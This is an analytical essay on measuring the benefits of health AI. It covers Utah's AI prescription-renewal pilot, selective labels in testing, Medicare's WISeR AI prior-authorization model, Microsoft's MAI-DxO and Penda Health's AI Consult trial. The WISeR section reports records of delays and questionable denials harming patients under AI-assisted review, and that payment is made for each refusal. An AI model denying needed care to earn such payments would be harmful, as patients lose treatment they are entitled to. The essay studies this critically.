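In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed several ways patients already renew prescriptions without a full review of their records. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of most medicines without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests. The office used these examples to argue that the AI has about as much information as several existing channels. But the same examples weaken the case for a large gain in access, because a new way to renew prescriptions adds less when patients already have several.

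Each alternative would help different people in the 1,000-renewals example. An emergency refill could cover most of the 250 patients whose renewals would have come late, since 30 days is usually long enough for a clinic to catch up. It would do less for the 100 who would never have got a renewal, because they would run out again a month later. Those patients could use a video visit, which Doctronic itself sells for $39. The AI renewal cost $4 at launch, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI therefore saves $35 and some time for patients who would have paid for the video visit, and lets the others get medicine they would have gone without.

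Emergency refills by pharmacists are already legal in Utah, so "usual care" should include them at the rate pharmacists provide them. If few pharmacists do, the state could also ask what would happen if it encouraged more to do so. Demand might be high. *Avoiding Treatment Interruptions*, a study of Australian community pharmacists, found that customers without a valid prescription asked for medicines every week, if not every day.

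Longer prescriptions would prevent some gaps because patients would renew less often. *Medication and health-related outcomes by prescription lengths*, a systematic review, cites a study in which patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs received enough medicine to cover 77% of days with 90-day prescriptions and 62% with 30-day ones. The true effect may be smaller, since another review, *Prescription and dispensing duration of medicines for hypertension and other chronic conditions*, found no randomized trials and notes that the usual measures of adherence are hard to separate from the number of days supplied. For example, someone who collects 90 days of tablets counts as covered for 90 days even if they stop taking them after a week.

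The number of renewals also depends on prescription length. A year's medicine takes about twelve 30-day renewals or four 90-day ones, and Doctronic's system can issue either. A company that reports the number of renewals would appear to provide three times as much access if it issued 30-day supplies instead of 90-day ones, although its patients would receive the same medicine with more trouble.

### Waiting time, satisfaction and repeat use

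Waiting time is easy to measure, but the result depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. The office's memorandum compares the few minutes an AI renewal takes with the weeks or months that new patients in Utah may wait for an appointment. That comparison is fair for someone without a doctor. However, the memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, which means nearly four in five have one. Most of those adults can ask their clinic for a renewal without booking as a new patient, so for them the AI should be compared with how long the clinic takes to answer.

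A shorter wait also matters only if the patient would otherwise have run out of medicine. Someone who asks a week early gains no days of treatment when the answer comes in ten minutes instead of three days. Doctronic's planned measure of the wait runs from the patient's request to the pharmacy's receipt of the prescription, so it leaves out people who never make a request and any delay in collecting the medicine.

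Satisfaction surveys can uncover problems such as confusing questions or rude handling of complaints. They are less useful for measuring need. Patients who received an unsuitable renewal may be just as pleased as other patients because they got what they asked for, and people who gave up while uploading their identity document may never receive the survey.

Repeat use, which Doctronic's founders cite, is somewhat better evidence of value, because people who pay again found the service worth at least the fee and the effort. It still doesn't show that they would otherwise have gone without, and short renewals generate repeat visits automatically. In other services, a return visit may even mean that the first contact didn't solve the problem. TechTarget's *Acute Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth Leads To More Follow-Up Care* reports that patients who used direct-to-consumer telehealth for respiratory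 infections had 4% more follow-up encounters than those who first went in person.

### Who gains

Utah's hopes for its pilots rest largely on rural residents and people without a regular doctor. An average can look good even if the service hardly reaches them. Suppose 10,000 people have prescriptions about to run out, 2,000 of them rural, and 1,000 of the 10,000 use the AI service:

| | Rural | Urban |
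|---|---|---|
| People who need a renewal | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| People who use the service | 40 | 960 |
| Users spared a late or missing renewal | 30 | 320 |
| As a share of users | 75% | 33% |
| As a share of people in need | 1.5% | 4% |

The service would have widened the gap between urban and rural patients because so few rural patients used it, even though the company could truthfully report that rural users benefit more than twice as often as urban users. To detect this, an evaluator needs to compare users with everyone who needed a renewal, then estimate the effect separately for rural and urban patients.

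Low rural uptake is a realistic worry. In the study by Mafi and colleagues, 52.6% of patients in the regions with the least telemedicine lived in rural areas, against 5.4% in the regions with the most. Visits rose by an estimated 3.4% for rural patients and fell by an estimated 4.4% for urban ones, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the groups differed. Subgroup estimates are usually less precise than estimates of the average effect, so a pilot meant to measure the effect on rural patients has to recruit enough of them from the start.

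An online service also solves only part of the problem of distance, because a rural patient still has to collect the medicine or have it delivered. Among people without a regular doctor, a renewal service may help those who recently moved or lost their doctor far more than those who have gone without care for years and have no prescription to renew.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy plans to look at effects on specific groups of patients later in the Doctronic pilot. Its memorandum also recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment, and recording the reason when they decline. One possible reason is that the patient has no previous provider, so these records would give a partial count of such patients. The count would miss those who accept the appointment.

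### Convenience as a benefit

The service still has some value for the 600 renewals that would have arrived on time without it. If 120 of those patients would otherwise have had to attend an appointment, at two hours each including travel, the service saved them 240 hours. Someone who loses pay to see a doctor, or who struggles to explain a request in English over the phone, is better off even if their health stays the same.

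There is also a good argument that additional care isn't waste. Comstock points out that calling extra visits "overuse" assumes people were getting the right amount of care when it was harder to reach, and they may have been getting too little. The patients in the Teladoc study were also fairly affluent, and the balance could be better among people whose main alternative is an emergency department. These are reasons to find out what the extra care achieved, which the claims data can't show because they don't distinguish useful consultations from unnecessary ones.

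An overseer should count convenience as a separate benefit, measured in hours, money or what patients would pay for it, after subtracting the effort of using the service. Doctronic's users photograph their medicine, upload identification, take a selfie and answer health questions, which could take longer than sending their clinic a message. An overseer could follow the example of Ashwood and colleagues, who included the time patients spent travelling to and attending visits and found that telehealth users still cost more overall. Saved hours can justify running a very safe service, but they are a weaker reason than prevented gaps in treatment to accept a risk of serious medication errors.

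### The records an overseer would need

Most of the missing information about access is in pharmacy fill records, which list when each patient collected a medicine and how many days it should last. An evaluator can use these records to calculate when patients ran out. *A method for calculating adherence to polypharmacy from dispensing data records* gives an example in which a patient collects 60 days of tablets and returns after 70 days, leaving a ten-day gap. The patient then collects 30 days of tablets but returns after 20, with ten days' worth left over. The next 60-day supply has to last 85 days, but the leftover tablets reduce the gap from 25 days to 15. An evaluator who ignored them would overstate the gaps that a faster renewal could close.

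The records should cover at least a year before each patient first used the service, and the time since. Doctronic already checks a national database of prescriptions before each renewal, so part of this history is obtainable. The overseer would need the same records for similar patients who didn't use the service.

Fill records rarely show why a patient has a gap in their medication. *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial*, which used pharmacy data on two blood-pressure drugs, found that the records seldom documented a decision to stop treatment. A patient whose doctor stopped the drug can therefore look the same in the records as one who couldn't get a renewal. Before deciding on a request, the service should also ask each patient who last prescribed the drug, when they last saw that prescriber, and whether they have already asked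 for a renewal elsewhere. The last question is more reliable than asking what they would have done, because it concerns something they have or haven't already done.

Independent clinicians would have to check a random sample of renewals against the patients' full medical records to find the 50 unsuitable ones. Doctronic's physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", according to Fierce Healthcare. If a patient's kidney function had worsened and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the reviewing doctor could both approve the renewal, and the company would record another case in which they agreed.

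## Measuring reduced overtesting and other avoided care

Some benefits consist of avoided care. Utah's examples include less overtesting and fewer emergency visits, and AI companies elsewhere earn money when patients avoid procedures. These benefits are harder to check than improved access because a test that wasn't done has no result to examine.

Overtesting means ordering tests whose expected benefit to the patient is too small to justify their cost and harm. Undertesting means failing to order tests that would have been worthwhile. A fall in testing is a benefit only if the avoided tests were ones patients didn't need.

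Suppose a group of clinics orders 2,000 heart tests a year, which find 160 cases of disease. It adopts an AI system that advises on testing, and the next year it orders 1,400. Assume that the patients are alike in both years and that the system caused the whole fall. The developer can report a 30% reduction in testing whatever the 600 dropped tests would have found:

| Share of the 600 dropped tests that would have found disease | Cases missed | Cases found by the other 1,400 tests | Share of the 1,400 tests that find disease |
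|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 154 | 11.0% |
| 5% | 30 | 130 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 60 | 100 | 7.1% |

The last column is the yield, the share of tests that find disease. Before the change it was 8%. The yield rises whenever the dropped tests found disease less often than average, so a developer can't use a rising yield as proof that the system dropped the right tests. It rises even in the second row, where the clinics miss 30 cases.

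The number of cases found is more informative. If it falls from 160 to 100, something has probably gone wrong. But chance alone could easily move it up or down by 25 from year to year, so the clinics would never notice six missed cases this way.

### The selective labels problem

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is known only for people who received a particular decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives diagnosis and pretrial release as examples. A clinic can't learn what a test it didn't order would have shown, and a court can't learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended if released.

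Without further assumptions, the number of cases missed in the example could be anything from 0 to 600. Statisticians can narrow this range if patients with similar records are equally likely to have the disease whether or not a doctor tested them. That assumption is doubtful because doctors also decide whom to test based on things the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data may support only a range of answers.

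The problem can also make an AI system look far more accurate than it is. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need treatment for a blocked artery. They trained the models only on patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the models ranked someone who needed treatment above someone who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked someone who later had a serious heart event above someone who didn't 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

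The explanation is that doctors usually order a catheterization for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. Some normal-looking ECGs therefore go with disease among tested patients, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat them as a warning sign. The pattern disappears among patients whom doctors saw no reason to test. Part of the drop in accuracy could come from using a different outcome for the untested group, but models trained on kinds of heart attack that do show up on an ECG still scored 68% to 71% on that outcome.

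Existing test results are more useful for measuring overtesting. Before launch, an evaluator can run the system on past patients who had the test, see which tests it would have dropped, and count how many of those found disease. Once doctors start following the system's advice, they no longer run the dropped tests, so this check may be harder to do after launch.

### Overtesting and undertesting for heart attacks

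In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied both errors without knowing the missing results. The paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a catheterization or a stress test, which checks the heart under exertion, after 2.9% of visits. The researchers measured yield as the share of these tests that led to a stent or bypass surgery, which was 14.6%.

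They first trained a model to predict, from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit, whether a test would lead to treatment. They used the model only to group patients by predicted risk, and judged the doctors' decisions by what then happened to the patients in each group. A poor model might therefore fail to find mistakes, but it couldn't create a group of untested patients with a high death rate.

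Among tested patients, the yield ranged from 1% in the lowest-risk tenth to 55% in the highest. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, compared with $46,000 for the highest-risk fifth. 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for good value. An evaluator who looked only at the average, about $90,000, would have concluded there was no overtesting.

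Undertesting was harder to establish because doctors had information that the model lacked. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. If the model's predictions had been right, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have found ten times as many cases as the doctors found, which the researchers considered implausible. When the researchers gave a model the ECGs that doctors had seen, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

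So they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart attack among untested patients over the next 30 days. Doctors' own guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients but 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups. Doctors might have recognised the danger and judged some of these patients too frail for treatment. However, the rate was still 4.3% among high-risk patients who hadn't even had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble.

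The final step used differences between clinical teams. Some emergency shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and which shift a patient got depended on when they arrived. If a patient whom one team leaves untested resembles a patient whom another team tests, the second patient's outcome helps to estimate the missing outcome for the first. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies the same idea for decisions such as bail and lending. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but high-risk patients had a death rate over the following year that was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third.

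That estimate looks too large, because it implies that about four in five of the extra tests saved a life within a year. In the paper's example of a Monday evening, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts 16.8%, so about three extra tests per hundred patients would have prevented 2.5 deaths. Chance may have inflated the figure, or the high-testing shifts may also have monitored heart patients more closely. The evidence that undertesting exists is much better than the evidence on its extent. The paper's estimate of how many tests doctors should have added ranges from 16% to 99.5% of the number they carried out, depending on the assumptions. The method also provides no information about patients whom no team would have tested.

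Even so, the study gives strong reason not to measure benefit by the number of tests. The teams that tested less overtested less but undertested more, so an AI system that copied them would reduce testing and miss more heart attacks. A system that replaced 600 useless tests with 600 valuable ones would not reduce the number of tests, but it could be much better for patients.

### Finding the disease that a system missed

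The most direct check is to carry out some of the dropped tests anyway. Suppose the clinics in the opening example test a random 200 of the 600 patients. They would expect to find about two cases if the true rate is 1% and about 20 if it is 10%, so they could easily tell the two apart. If they found none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or nine cases among the 600. The check uses up a third of the savings, but it is needed only once for each version of the system. It is easier to justify for a blood test than for an invasive procedure.

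If more testing isn't possible, the overseer has to rely on follow-up, which should include everyone the system advised against testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had national death records, so they could count deaths wherever they occurred. They could count other events only when patients returned to the same hospital system, so they probably missed some. A company that waits for its customers to report missed diagnoses would miss many more events.

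The follow-up also has to last long enough for the disease to cause symptoms. A month is enough to detect many untreated heart attacks, but a slow-growing cancer might not cause symptoms until long after a 12-month pilot has ended. Comparisons with tested patients can also be biased, because simply being in hospital for a test makes people more likely to receive a diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore ignored diagnoses made in the first 30 days when comparing shifts.

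Small numbers also make harm hard to detect. Suppose a third of missed cases lead to a serious event within 30 days, and about seven of the 600 patients would have had such an event anyway. Sixty missed cases would add 20 events, which an evaluator would notice. Six missed cases would add only two, which an evaluator could not distinguish from chance. If the 600 patients show no clear rise in events over a month, that is therefore good evidence against a large rise in missed disease but poor evidence against a modest one.

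### Medicare's payments for avoided procedures

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, is testing AI on a much larger scale to reduce unnecessary care. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model pays private companies to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published the original design in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031. It covers procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

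Doctors can ask the company for approval in advance (prior authorization), or perform the procedure and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company may use AI to approve a request, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. If they perform the procedure anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, they can appeal.

For each refused request that qualifies, the May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) sets the company's payment as follows:

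payment = 25% × regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the procedure. The discount is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100%, depending mainly on the company's accuracy and speed. With a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 3%, a company with the highest score earns $2,425 for a refusal and one with the lowest earns about $2,180. Neither earns anything for an approval.

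CMS deserves credit for including a counterfactual in the formula, which few developers' benefit reports attempt. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made under its old reviews. But the formula doesn't account for patients who would have changed their minds before the procedure, or for those who will have a different treatment instead.

In an invented example, a company refuses 100 requests worth $10,000 each, and the formula counts $970,000 in savings. The old reviews would have rejected three of the procedures, ten more would never have gone ahead, and 30 of the patients have another treatment costing $8,000 each. Medicare's spending on care then falls by $630,000. After paying the company $242,500, Medicare keeps $387,500, or 40% of the counted savings. The formula can also undercount savings, because it leaves out unnecessary procedures that doctors no longer request.

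A delay can also count as a saving. The guide treats a request made at least 120 days after a refusal as a new one. If a company refuses a procedure in January and approves it for the same patient in June, it apparently keeps the payment for the January refusal, even though Medicare ends up paying for the procedure.

None of these figures shows whether patients needed the refused procedures. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards, including regular audits and repayment of the company's fee after a successful appeal. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. Audits can catch some of the rest, but they check whether a refusal followed Medicare's coverage rules, not whether the patient would have benefited from the procedure.

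CMS also plans to monitor outcomes such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths, and has promised an independent evaluation. It used similar measures for an earlier programme that required prior authorization for routine ambulance journeys, and reports that they showed no harm. They suited that programme because a kidney patient who can't get to dialysis soon ends up in hospital. They are less suitable for WISeR because many of its procedures treat pain or incontinence, and a patient whom a company wrongly refuses could suffer for years without going to hospital. The plan to look for increases in painkiller prescriptions and alternative surgery may therefore be more informative.

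There are already signs that the model is holding up care that patients need. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. The records include accounts of widespread delays and denials, and of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Some doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous."

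These accounts show the problems are real, but complaints can't show what share of refusals was wrong, because people rarely write in about a request that went smoothly. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June. The most useful data would compare the later health of refused patients with that of similar patients in other states.

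WISeR introduced prior authorization and AI-assisted review at the same time, so even a comparison with states that have neither would measure their combined effect, not the effect of AI alone. If human reviewers could prevent the same procedures at a similar cost, the AI's own contribution would be small.

### What simulated patients can show

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI models that debate a diagnosis like a panel of doctors and weigh the cost of each test before ordering it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the simulation in which Microsoft tested it. A separate language model holds the details of a patient's case, including test results, and reveals them only on request. Once the system names a diagnosis, the simulation checks it against the known answer and adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

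*Science* published the latest results for Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. Microsoft also reported that the system's estimated diagnostic costs were a third to a half of those of existing systems.

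The simulation gives better evidence about avoided testing than a fall in the number of tests does, because it doesn't have selective labels: researchers know the right diagnosis whichever tests the system orders. If the system skips a scan and still makes the right diagnosis, it didn't need the scan to diagnose that case. The simulation can therefore show that, on these cases, cheaper testing need not mean more missed diagnoses.

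However, all 304 cases involved a disease unusual or difficult enough for a leading journal to publish. Overtesting is most common among people with little or nothing wrong, so these cases can't show how many healthy people the system would send for a scan. The test results are also partly artificial, because the language model made up a plausible result for any test the real patient never had.

A saving relative to other AI systems is not a saving for a hospital that doesn't use them. 박 also cites the technology news site TechCrunch, which objected that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, not general doctors. Doctors who use the system might still order the tests it skips, to be safe. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has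 arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could measure avoided tests if it includes similar patients whose doctors don't have the system.

### Avoided emergency visits

A service can prevent emergency visits by keeping people well, for example by renewing a blood-pressure prescription before the patient runs out. It can also prevent them by advising people who feel ill to stay at home. Both reduce the number of visits, but the second can leave a real emergency untreated.

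Companies that give such advice may be tempted to count each piece of it as an avoided visit. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people that they don't need an emergency department:

| What happens | People |
|---|---|
| They would not have gone anyway | 700 |
| They would have gone, and still go | 60 |
| They stay at home instead of going, and did not need emergency care | 228 |
| They stay at home instead of going, and did need emergency care | 12 |

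The chatbot prevented 240 visits, including 12 that patients should have made. At $1,000 a visit, it saved at most $240,000, before the cost of treating those 12 patients later, but the company could claim $1 million by counting 1,000 prevented visits. If the chatbot also sends 100 people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, the net reduction is only 140 visits, even though those 100 may include the people it helped most.

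The company's conversation records can't separate these groups. An evaluator would need to count emergency visits at any hospital, admissions, and deaths among everyone offered the service and among similar people who weren't. It would be good news if visits for minor complaints fell with no rise in admissions or deaths, but a fall in visits for heart attacks would be alarming unless the service had also helped prevent them.

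## From a process measure to a health outcome

Overseers would most like to know about hospital admissions and deaths, but these are too rare for most pilots to measure. Companies therefore tend to report process measures, such as the number of renewals, and leave the reader to infer that patients' health improved. For a renewal service, the reasoning is that patients who can renew easily are less likely to run out of medicine, so they take more of their pills, so fewer of them die. As a formula:

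deaths prevented = patients × share who take the medicine only because of the service × risk of death without the medicine × proportion of that risk the medicine removes

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Renewals are a good surrogate for deaths only if every step in the formula holds. The evidence is usually best for the last step. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994) found that simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reduced deaths compared with a placebo over a median of 5.4 years. That is strong evidence that the drug works in such patients, but it doesn't show how many more people would take it because of a renewal service.

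### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

People making the case for such services often skip these steps and quote a total of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from non-adherence, the failure to take medicine as prescribed. The American Heart Association's *Medication Adherence and CVD Fact Sheet* gives this as the number of preventable deaths. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, repeated it in May, and Utah has used it too. Merck Manuals' *Adherence to a Medication Regimen* gives the same number, but only for deaths from cardiovascular disorders. The two versions are probably not both right, since people also die from failing to take medicines for other diseases.

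In *The unstoppable momentum of a medical “fact” with no source*, Firlik (2022) describes trying to find the original calculation. She is a neurosurgeon who in 2009 started a company to improve adherence, and she wanted the figure for her presentation to investors. Each paper she checked cited a different secondary source. The earliest reference she could find was a report on causes of death from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and it didn't mention non-adherence. Such reports are based on death certificates, which don't allow non-adherence as a cause of death.

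The sources Firlik traced therefore lead to no calculation of the figure. She used it anyway, partly because respected journals and her competitors did. She accepts that she may have missed a sound source, and suspects the true number is higher, especially if it includes deaths to which non-adherence merely contributed.

Even a correct total would overstate what a renewal service could achieve, because it would count all the deaths prevented if everyone took their medicine as prescribed. People stop taking medicine for many reasons, including side effects, cost and forgetfulness, and the families of Firlik's patients often told her that the patient was "not a pill person". If difficulty renewing prescriptions caused 5% of the 125,000 deaths, a service that removed the difficulty for everyone could prevent about 6,000 of them. A service that reached a tenth of the affected patients could prevent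 about 600.

### Why people who take their pills live longer

Another way to estimate the benefit is to compare patients who take their medicine with patients who don't. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in heart attack survivors, shows how misleading this can be. In 1980, its researchers published a comparison of death rates between patients who took their pills reliably and those who didn't.

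*Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, from the James Lind Library, gives figures for one of the drugs, clofibrate. Among patients assigned to it, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. An analyst with only these figures might conclude that taking clofibrate properly prevents nearly ten deaths per hundred patients.

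But the trial also had a placebo group, in which 19.4% of patients died, compared with 18.2% of the whole clofibrate group. Chance could easily explain that difference. If clofibrate had caused the whole gap between patients who took it faithfully and those who didn't, the death rate in the placebo group should have been at least as high as the 24.6% among patients who took little clofibrate, but it was much lower. Patients who took the placebo faithfully also died less often than those who didn't, although it contained no active drug.

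Researchers call this form of confounding the healthy-adherer effect. People who take their pills reliably may also smoke less, keep their appointments and have more support at home, and severe illness can make people stop taking pills. A 2006 meta-analysis of adherence and mortality by Simpson and colleagues found the same pattern with placebos. Relias Media's *Medication Non-Adherence with CHD Outcomes* describes a separate review of heart disease research that found three studies in which patients who took their placebo reliably did better.

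Some statisticians think that analysts with enough data can correct for the effect. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018) argues that this is possible even in the trial that others cite as proof that it isn't. The trial's placebo group can be used to test a correction. Since the placebo presumably does nothing, a method that fully corrects for the differences between patients should find that taking it reliably makes little difference to survival. A company that runs a renewal service has no placebo group, and probably knows much less about its patients than the trial's doctors did. If it reports that patients who renew on time go to hospital less often than those who lapse, most of the difference could be the healthy-adherer effect.

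### What happened when trials removed a barrier

Randomized trials that make medicine easier to get avoid this problem. Two large trials tested whether removing the cost of medicine to patients would improve their health. Cost is a different barrier from a slow renewal, but the reasoning that links removing the barrier to fewer deaths is the same.

| | MI FREEE (2011) | ACCESS (2023) |
|---|---|---|
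| Patients | 5,855 insured Americans who had recently had a heart attack | 4,761 low-income Canadians aged 65 or over at high risk of heart disease or stroke |
| Free medicines | Three types of heart drug | 15 types of heart and diabetes drug |
| Gain in adherence | 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the drug | 3% to 3.5% for two common types of drug |
| Main outcome, relative to usual charges | 7% lower (95% interval: 18% lower to 4% higher) | 16% lower (34% lower to 7% higher) |

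The main outcome in MI FREEE was a major vascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, or a procedure to restore blood flow. It occurred in 17.6% of patients with free medicine and 18.8% of the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Post-Myocardial Infarction Free Rx Event and Economic Evaluation* (2011). Healio's *Eliminating copays for common heart, diabetes drugs does not improve CV outcomes* (2023) reports that the main outcome in ACCESS combined deaths, heart attacks, strokes, procedures and some hospital admissions.

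Adherence improved slightly in both trials. In MI FREEE, making the drugs free raised adherence to statins, the class that includes simvastatin, from 49.0% to 55.1%, closing only about an eighth of the gap to perfect adherence. Free medicine saved the ACCESS patients an average of 35 Canadian dollars a month. The American College of Cardiology's *Eliminating Copays for Preventive Drugs Does Not Reduce Cardiac Events* (2023) reports that many of these patients were already taking their medicine as prescribed and that low-income patients face many barriers besides cost.

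Neither trial showed a clear reduction in its main outcome, but the medicines could still be effective and adherence could still matter, because a small gain in adherence should produce only a small gain in health. Suppose the drugs halve the risk of a vascular event in people who take all their pills, with proportionally less protection for people who take some of them. Raising average adherence from 45% to 50% would then reduce events by about 3%. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that reliably at MI FREEE's event rate. ACCESS was also less informative than planned, because its researchers expected 14 events per 100 patients a year and saw 8.4.

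The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the most favourable results. Major vascular events, a secondary outcome that excludes procedures, were 14% less common under free coverage in MI FREEE, a statistically significant difference. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy*, a review of such interventions, reports a 31% reduction in strokes. But if protection is proportional to the pills taken, raising adherence from 49.0% to 55.1% would reduce events by only 12%, even with a drug that prevented every event when taken as prescribed. The larger reductions are probably partly luck, unless free medicine also helped patients in some other way.

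Savings are no easier to establish. In MI FREEE, insurers spent $926 more per patient on drugs when patients got them free. The review estimated that total health spending was 11% lower, but the interval ranged from 50% lower to 56% higher. ACCESS found no difference in total costs.

ACCESS also tested a health education programme designed by an advertising firm. People in the comparison group got a link to general health information, according to the trial's protocol, *Assessing outcomes of enhanced chronic disease care through patient education*. The programme did not improve adherence, but the rate of the main outcome was 22% lower, a result that only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the researchers had measured only adherence, they would have called free medicine a success and the education programme a failure. The evidence of a health benefit is slightly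 stronger for the education programme, although nobody knows how it worked.

### How modest overstatements compound

An invented example shows what happens when a company is a little optimistic at each step. Suppose 10,000 patients with heart disease use an AI renewal service for a year:

| Step | Company's assumption | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who would otherwise have gone without the medicine | 15% | 10% |
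| Share of those who take it once they have it | 90% | 60% |
| Yearly risk of death without the medicine | 3% | 2% |
| Proportion of that risk the medicine removes | 30% | 20% |
| **Deaths prevented in a year** | **12** | **2.4** |

Each of the four assumptions is 1.5 times too high, and none of them looks outrageous. Multiplied together, they make the company's estimate of lives saved about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5).

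The company could easily get all four figures wrong. It could get the first by asking customers what they would have done without the service, and the second by assuming that people swallow the pills they collect. It could take the third from a trial whose patients were sicker than its own customers, and the fourth from a comparison inflated by the healthy-adherer effect. The errors compound when the company picks the more flattering figure each time, though some would cancel out if it were as likely to guess too low as too high.

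Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring something later in the chain. If they compare how much medicine similar patients take with and without the service, they no longer need the first two assumptions. With the two that remain, they would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.25 instead of 5.

### AI Consult and patients in Nairobi

The same question arises when an AI system advises clinicians. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinical officer's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer makes the final decision.

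*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinical officers in each clinic access to the tool. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then checked the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The researchers estimated that using it for all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of them.

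This is much better evidence than an agreement rate, because it includes a randomized comparison with care given without the tool. But the doctors judged written records, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some may have treated patients no differently and only recorded more of what they did. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Grading by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a similar model had already checked the notes, so officers had in effect been writing to the grader's standards.

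Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients gave an answer. If it was real, then over 400,000 visits a year about 2,000 more patients would feel better and the tool would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors, or about 14 errors for each additional patient who felt better. A gap this large isn't surprising, because the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in roughly half of all visits, and nearly all patients who answered felt better anyway.

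Patients' reactions can be a poor surrogate too. Patients who received medicines the reviewers thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of the others). They may simply have been pleased to get the medicine they wanted.

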